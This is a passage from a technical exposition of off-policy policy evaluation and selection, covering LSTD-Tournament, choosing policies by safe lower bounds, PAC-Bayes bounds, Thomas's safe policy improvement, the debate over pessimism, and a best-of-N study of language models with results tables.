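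But more splits don't add data. On the original ten-round log, "always B" scores 1.0. Over all ways of splitting that log in half, the average squared difference is 0.45 for the old model, which predicts 0.9, and 0.60 for a perfect model, which predicts 0.6, so cross-validation would wrongly select the old model. Cief and colleagues' error bound has a separate term for an unrepresentative log, and more splits don't reduce that term. The method also requires correct propensities and overlap, because its standard of comparison is biased without them.

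For sequences of decisions, importance weighting usually varies too much to serve as that standard. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, instead compare candidate value functions with each other. For each record, they calculate candidate $i$'s residual

$$\epsilon_i=Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma\,Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

If $Q_i$ is correct, its residual $\epsilon_i$ averages zero in every situation, and so does the product of $\epsilon_i$ and any function of the situation and action. LSTD-Tournament pairs candidate $i$ with each rival $j$. It multiplies $\epsilon_i$ by $Q_i$ and by $Q_j$, averages each product over the log, and takes the larger absolute average as the score. It selects the candidate whose highest score across all rivals is lowest.

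Suppose that on the help site, where each visit is a single decision, one candidate gives A a value of 0.5 and B 0.9, while the other has the correct values of 0.5 and 0.6. The wrong candidate's residual averages 0.3 in the 20% of rounds with B. Multiplying this residual by each candidate's value for B gives averages over all rounds of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.054 and 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.036. The wrong candidate's score is the larger of these, 0.054, while the correct candidate scores 0. If the site had shown B in only 0.2% of rounds, the wrong candidate's score would be 0.00054, which chance errors could easily hide.

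The guarantee in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* requires one of the candidates to be correct and the log to contain enough information to tell the two functions in each pair apart. The method gave promising results in a simulated hopping task. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) proves a guarantee for a version of the method when no candidate is exactly right. This guarantee compares the selected function's error with that of the best candidate, so if every candidate overrates the same action by 0.3, the selected function will too.

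## How can a policy be chosen so that its reported value is safe?

A company that has to choose a policy and report its value can compute a safe lower bound on the value of each candidate policy, adopt the policy with the highest bound, and report that bound as the policy's value.

Suppose a shop is considering two new policies for recommending products, A and B. Its current policy earns 0.55 per visitor.

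| | Score | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Policy B | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

If the shop chooses the policy with the highest score, it adopts A and reports 0.70, although A may be worth only 0.50, which is less than the shop earns now. If it chooses the policy with the highest lower bound, it adopts B and reports 0.58. As long as both bounds hold, B improves on what the shop earns now by at least 0.03.

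### Why the rule works

Let $L(\pi)$ be the lower bound for policy $\pi$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the candidate with the highest bound. Suppose the bounds of all candidates hold at once. Then for every rival $\pi$,

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi).$$

The first inequality means that the reported number is at most the chosen policy's value. The second holds because no candidate has a higher bound than $\hat\pi$. Subtracting both ends from $V(\pi)$ limits what the shop can lose by not choosing the rival:

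$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi)-L(\pi)=\big[\hat V(\pi)-L(\pi)\big]+\big[V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is the rival's margin, and the second is its overshoot, the amount by which its value exceeds its score. If an upper bound $U(\pi)$ also holds for the rival, the loss is at most $U(\pi)-L(\pi)$, the width of the rival's interval. In the example, if A's upper margin is also 0.20, its interval runs from 0.50 to 0.90, so the shop loses at most 0.40 by choosing B. Since B is worth at least 0.58, the loss is at most 0.32.

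When the shop chooses by score, the limit is different:

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is now the amount by which the winner's value is overestimated, and the winner may be the candidate whose value is estimated least accurately from the log. Choosing the candidate with the highest lower bound replaces this error with the rival's margin. A poorly estimated candidate can then harm the choice only if it is the best one.

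Only the loss limit depends on choosing the highest bound. If all bounds hold at once, the shop could adopt A and safely report 0.50. Choosing the highest bound gives the shop the highest value it can safely report.

If no candidate's lower bound exceeds the current policy's value, the shop keeps the current policy. Under this rule, the shop ends up with a worse policy only if some candidate's true value is below its lower bound. The rule assumes that the current policy's value, 0.55, is known. If the shop has to estimate that value too, it can score the candidate and the current policy on the same rounds and compute a lower bound on the average difference between their scores. Errors common to both scores cancel in that difference.

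### Why separate 95% bounds are not enough

Suppose a site has 20 policies that are all worth 0.50, and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. A 95% lower bound for one policy is its score minus 0.082, and each bound has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.50. The site reports the highest of the 20 bounds, which exceeds 0.50 if any of them does. The probability of that is $1-0.95^{20}=64\%$.

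Dividing the error probability among the candidates fixes this, as it did for test scores. Each bound then has to hold with probability 99.75%, the margin grows to 0.140, and the highest bound is too high in just under 5% of cases. The shares don't have to be equal, so the site can give a promising policy a larger share, and therefore a smaller margin, as long as it decides this before seeing the scores.

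Kuzborskij and colleagues tested the rule with their self-normalised bound, dividing the error probability among three candidates, one of which they had built to be almost always right. On eight real classification datasets, the policies chosen using the bound earned an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91. Policies chosen using a doubly robust estimate earned between 0.21 and 0.91, and matched the others only on the largest dataset, which had about 28,000 records. Because there were only ten trials per dataset and one candidate was nearly perfect, we can infer little from these differences about how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

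Dividing the error probability makes the bounds looser than necessary when the candidates often take the same actions, because their bounds then tend to fail together. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, account for this by giving each record a random multiplier with mean 0 and variance 1 and using that multiplier in every candidate's score. They compute how far each score moves, in standard errors, and keep the largest move among the candidates. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these largest moves is the number of standard errors to subtract.

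Dividing the error probability equally among eight candidates would require subtracting 2.50 standard errors. If the eight scores always moved together, 1.64 would be enough, the same as for a single policy. The method is approximate and works well only if the log is long enough for the scores to be roughly normal.

### Bounds for very large sets of policies

A learning program may search a set of policies too large to list. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims have the program maximise a penalised score,

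$$\hat V_c(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2(\pi)}{n}},$$

where $\hat V_c$ is an importance-weighted score with capped weights, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the observed variance of the weighted rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages policies whose scores depend on a few heavily weighted rounds.

The penalty comes from a lower bound that holds for every policy in the set at once. The margin in that bound also grows with the logarithm of the covering number, which is the smallest number of policies needed for every policy in the set to be close to at least one of them. In practice, $\lambda$ is chosen by its results on held-out data, so the penalised score guides the search but is not itself a safe lower bound.

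The policy that memorised its log shows why the covering number matters. On a log of 10,000 rounds with A and B shown equally often, half of its weighted rewards are 2 and half are 0, so they have a mean of 1.0, which is its score, and a variance of 1. "Always A" has a score of about 0.5 and a variance of 0.75. With $\lambda=1$, the penalties are 0.010 and 0.009, so the memorising policy stays far ahead. But a set that allows any choice for each of $n$ visitors contains $2^n$ policies. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to $n$, so the full margin doesn't shrink as more rounds are logged.

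PAC-Bayes bounds, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, replace the size of the set with a distance. Before seeing the log, the analyst chooses a probability distribution $\rho_0$ over policies. If weighted rewards lie between 0 and $b$, a standard version states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every distribution $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\rho}V(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\rho}\hat V(\pi)-b\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\Vert\rho_0)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

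The analyst can choose $\rho$ after seeing the log, because the bound holds for all distributions at once. If the site draws a policy from $\rho$ in each round, it follows one randomised policy, whose value is the left-hand side of the bound.

For example, $\rho_0$ could be a normal distribution centred on the logging policy's parameters, and $\rho$ one with the same spread centred on the learned parameters. If the centres are $d$ standard deviations apart, the KL divergence is $d^2/2$. With 10,000 rounds, $b=1$ and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.025 for $d=3$ and 0.15 for $d=30$. The margin does not depend on how many policies the program could have chosen. Ben London and Ted Sandler used a bound of this kind in 2019 to justify penalising a learned policy for moving away from the logging policy.

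### A final test that can end in "no change"

The site can avoid the need for simultaneous bounds by setting data aside for a single test. Thomas developed a procedure that uses one fifth of the log to choose a candidate policy and the other four fifths to compute a lower bound on that policy's value alone. If the bound reaches a required value, such as the current policy's value, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". In early experiments, choosing and testing on the same data had led to far too many bad policies.

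With 10,000 rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, a bound that holds for 1,000 policies at once has a margin of 0.022. A bound for one policy on 8,000 test rounds has a margin of 0.014, but the site has to choose that policy using only the other 2,000.

The policy with the highest score on the small training part may have little chance of passing. Thomas's program therefore predicts the lower bound each policy would get on the test part. It picks the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass, or the one with the highest predicted bound if none are. When data are scarce, the program searches only mixtures of a new policy with the initial one and chooses the proportions by cross-validation. For example, if the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, an equal mixture can take it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

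These choices affect how often the program finds an improvement, but they don't affect safety, because they are made without the test data. In one simulated task, the program returned a policy in every trial once it had 5,000 recorded attempts.

The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a bad policy, so every policy it does return could still be bad. Thomas gives the example of a program that meets the safety requirement by returning "No Solution Found" 95% of the time and a bad policy otherwise. He had earlier called his method "high confidence policy improvement" but dropped the name because the method doesn't guarantee an improvement.

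This matters to a company that tests many weak ideas. Suppose it tests 100 policies over several years, each on fresh data. Ten are better than the current policy, and the test detects half of them. If the other 90 pass as often as the guarantee allows, 4.5 of them pass on average. Nearly half of the adopted policies are then worse than the one the company had.

Repeating the test also increases the chance of error. If each test has an error probability of $\delta$, the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds can reach $k\delta$. A company that doesn't know how many tests it will run can allow an error probability of $\delta/(t(t+1))$ for test number $t$, because these probabilities sum to $\delta$ over all $t$.

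### How often such tests find an improvement

*Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) tests a similar procedure that collects new data in every round. The procedure adds part of the new data to its training set, improves its policy, and uses the rest of the data to compute a 95% lower bound with the bootstrap. It stops when the bound exceeds the average reward of the existing policy.

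In the simulated task with the weak car, each round had 20 attempts for training and 280 for testing. The researchers ran ten rounds and repeated the experiment 40 times. Two of the three learning methods produced policies better than the existing one. The average bounds from a simulated model of the task and from a weighted version of doubly robust estimation showed this improvement, but those from self-normalised importance weighting never did. With one of the learning methods, the first two sets of bounds both showed the improvement in the fourth round, after 1,200 attempts. The results were similar in a task of swinging up a pendulum.

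On the car task, the bounds exceeded the true value in about 5% of cases or fewer, with two slight exceptions. These rates are imprecise because they come from only 40 repetitions. A method whose bounds exceed the true value 10% of the time would do so at most twice in 40 trials about 22% of the time.

The 5% also applies to only one test at a time, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out. They advise relying on it only for the last round, but that is the round in which a policy passed. If ten successive policies were all worse than the existing one and each independently had a 5% chance of passing, the procedure would adopt a worse policy in about 40% of runs.

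They also applied the procedure to the records of 19,418 sepsis patients. Importance weighting gave the learned policy a slightly higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions, but its lower bound never showed an improvement. The simulated model didn't show one either, probably because it couldn't represent how patients' conditions change. The doubly robust bound eventually rose enough to indicate an improvement. The methods therefore led to different decisions, and nobody knows the policy's true value. There were too few patients to use new test data each time, so all 20 evaluations used the same test patients. The bounds don't account for this reuse or for hidden causes.

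### The case for and against pessimism

Researchers call choosing by lower bounds pessimism. Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang analysed it for sequences of decisions in 2021. Their program works backward from the last step, as fitted Q evaluation does. At each step $h$, it subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from the estimated value of action $a$ in situation $s$, and then picks the action with the highest result. If every penalty is at least as large as the error it guards against, the learned policy satisfies

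$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where the average is over the situations and actions that the best policy $\pi^*$ would encounter. The factor of 2 has the same origin as the two brackets in the earlier proof, the rival's margin and its overshoot.

The log therefore has to cover what the best policy does, but not what every other policy would do. Choosing by estimates alone can fail even with that coverage. Suppose one action is worth 0.60 and appears in 1,000 rounds, while 100 others are worth 0.50 and appear once each. Some of those 100 will almost certainly have a perfect average reward, so choosing by average reward picks one of them and loses 0.10. More rounds with the first action wouldn't help. Simultaneous 95% lower bounds are about 0.54 for the first action and below zero for all the others, so choosing by lower bound picks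 the first action.

Jin, Yang and Wang also proved that when rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, no method can do much better in the worst case.

Pessimism isn't the only reasonable rule. In 2021, Chenjun Xiao and colleagues studied choices among a finite number of actions. They compared pessimistic rules, which subtract a margin from each action's average reward, with rules that add a margin or use the average alone. The largest possible expected loss is the same for all these rules, apart from constant factors.

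Suppose action A is known to be worth 0.50, and action B has two successes in four trials. This record is equally likely whether B is worth 0.25 or 0.75. A pessimist takes A and loses 0.25 if B is worth 0.75, while an optimist takes B and loses 0.25 if B is worth 0.25. No rule can avoid both losses, because the record is the same in both cases.

Xiao and colleagues also showed that no rule is optimal in every environment, and that any rule that is optimal in one has a far larger loss in some other. They proposed a criterion that gives more weight to environments where the best action's value is easy to estimate, and pessimism does well by that criterion. So the argument for pessimism depends on whether someone cares more about missing good options that the log supports or good options that it barely contains.

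Pessimism makes choosing the worse policy more likely on the original help site, where article B is better but rarer in the log. With 1,000 rounds, the standard errors of the importance-weighted scores are 0.019 for "always A" and 0.051 for "always B". Choosing by score picks the worse policy, "always A", in about 5% of logs. Choosing by simultaneous 95% lower bounds picks it in about 27%, because the margin subtracted from B's score is 0.063 larger than the margin subtracted from A's.

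This preference for familiar actions can perpetuate itself. If the site adopts "always A" and shows nothing else, it collects no more evidence about B, and B's margin never shrinks. Programs that keep learning while they act therefore often use upper bounds to decide what to try. A site can also serve most visitors with a policy that has a high lower bound and show B to the rest.

### Disappointment and certificates

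The decision theorists Bart Van Parys, Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn (2021) define out-of-sample disappointment as the probability that a decision turns out worse than its reported value. They require this probability to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$ as the number of records $n$ grows, for a chosen rate $r$, and look for the method that reports the highest values under this requirement.

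Under some regularity conditions, one method is best in every environment. Let $\hat P$ be the observed distribution of outcomes. The method gives each policy the value

$$L(\pi)=\min_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\Vert Q)\le r}V_Q(\pi),$$

and picks the policy for which this is highest. Here the divergence measures how surprising the records would be if $Q$ were the true distribution. The robust bound for future changes measured divergence in the opposite direction, because it asked how far the future might move from the past.

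For yes-or-no rewards, this bound is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when the success rate is very high. Suppose there are 1,000 visitors and $r=\ln(20)/1000$, so that $e^{-rn}$ is 0.05. A success rate of 0.60 gives a lower bound of about 0.56 with either method. A success rate of 0.95 gives 0.931 with this bound and 0.911 with Hoeffding's inequality.

For one policy with yes-or-no rewards, the 5% limit holds at any sample size. When the method chooses among many policies, the result describes how fast the probability of disappointment falls as the number of records grows, and for a given number of records that probability may be above $e^{-rn}$. The basic setting also assumes that the records show how every decision would have turned out, but a log of past actions shows only the outcomes of the actions taken.

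*Certified Decisions* (Isaiah Andrews and Jiafeng Chen, 2025) studies decisions that come with a certificate, which in terms of rewards is a safe lower bound $L$ on the value of the chosen policy. The analyst doesn't have to know the reader's alternative. A reader who already earns 0.55 adopts the policy if $L$ is above 0.55, and one who earns 0.65 adopts it only if $L$ is above 0.65. Each of them adopts a policy worse than their alternative with probability at most $\delta$.

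Andrews and Chen prove that anyone looking for high certificates can restrict the search to worst-case choices over a confidence set, meaning a set of possible environments that contains the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. The idea behind the proof is short. Take any method that produces a policy $\hat\pi$ and a certificate $L$, and let $C$ be the set of environments in which $\hat\pi$ is worth at least $L$. The true environment is in $C$ exactly when the certificate is correct, so $C$ is a confidence set. Then

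$$\max_\pi\min_{\theta\in C}V_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;\min_{\theta\in C}V_\theta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L .$$

The policy with the best worst case over $C$ therefore has a certificate at least as high as the original one.

This is consistent with the findings of Xiao and colleagues, who judged rules by how much reward they lose, because a rule can choose well on average and still have low certificates. The theorem also doesn't specify which confidence set to use, and different sets can rank different policies highest.

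### Accurate estimates and harmless choices

The best-of-N study by Schweisthal and colleagues shows that the most accurate estimator is not always the safest one for choosing a policy. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. A larger $N$ helps if the ratings are good, but it also increases the chance that the program picks a bad response it has overrated. Each value of $N$ is a candidate policy, and $N=1$ is the unchanged model.

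The log has one graded response per prompt. Importance weighting would normally require the probability of that response, which companies that sell access to language models often don't provide. However, best-of-N depends only on how responses rank. If a share $F$ of the model's responses to the same prompt have lower ratings, and there are no ties, the importance weight is

$$w=N F^{N-1}.$$

An analyst can estimate this weight by having the model generate more responses and counting how many rank lower. With $N=256$, the highest-rated responses have weights near 256 and a mid-ranked response has a weight of almost zero. In the study's log of 3,973 maths problems, the effective sample size fell to about 25 at $N=256$.

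The researchers compared two rules for choosing $N$ for three small language models and two scoring programs, OASST and Skywork. The first picks the $N$ with the highest estimate. The second picks the $N$ with the highest simultaneous lower bound on the improvement over $N=1$, and keeps $N=1$ if no bound is positive. The researchers prove that as the log grows, the chance that the second rule makes the model worse falls to 5% or less, and that this rule eventually finds the best $N$ on the list.

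The table gives results for doubly robust estimates over 100 repetitions. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy on separate test problems, and a choice counts as harmful if it lowers accuracy at all.

| Model, scoring program | Gain by estimate | Harmful by estimate | Gain by bound | Harmful by bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, OASST | −0.82 | 73% | −0.19 | 14% |
| Llama, OASST | −0.09 | 53% | −0.05 | 12% |
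| Gemma, OASST | 4.51 | 0% | 3.98 | 0% |
| Qwen, Skywork | 2.91 | 0% | 2.23 | 0% |
| Llama, Skywork | 15.07 | 0% | 14.12 | 0% |
| Gemma, Skywork | 22.91 | 0% | 20.57 | 0% |

Using lower bounds prevented most of the harmful choices but reduced the gain somewhat in cases where there was no harm to prevent. The 14% rate is well above the promised 5%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers attribute it to intervals that were too narrow at large $N$, where few graded responses had any weight. When they added $N=512$ to the list, the rate for Qwen with OASST rose to 33%.

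For that pair, $N=1$ was the best choice, and the most accurate of the three estimators was the least safe, with the order fully reversed between accuracy and safety. The outcome model uses a response's rating to predict the probability that the response is correct.

| Estimator | Typical error at N = 256 | 95% interval contains the true value | Harmful by bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 0.018 | 0% | 100% |
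| Doubly robust | 0.058 | 85% | 14% |
| Importance weighting | 0.187 | 94% | 1% |

The outcome model had the smallest error, but nearly all of it was persistent bias, which its very narrow intervals did not account for. Its choices lost points every time, though only 0.28 on average. Importance weighting was safe partly because its wide intervals seldom justified a change. For Qwen with the Skywork program, always using $N=256$ gained 3.11 points, while choosing by the lower bounds from importance weighting gained only 0.38 on average.

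Biased estimates can also lead to good choices. For Llama with OASST, the outcome model's intervals never contained the true value when $N$ was 4 or more, yet its choices gained 0.33 points and did no harm. If a model's estimates are too high by the same amount for every candidate, the candidates' order doesn't change.

A separate simulation gradually increased the outcome model's errors. Selecting by the model's estimates remained beneficial up to a certain point, even though the estimates were already far off. With larger errors, this method selected $N=256$ and made the policy worse in every repetition. Selecting by the model's lower bounds was also harmful every time, because those bounds allowed for chance error but not for the model's bias.
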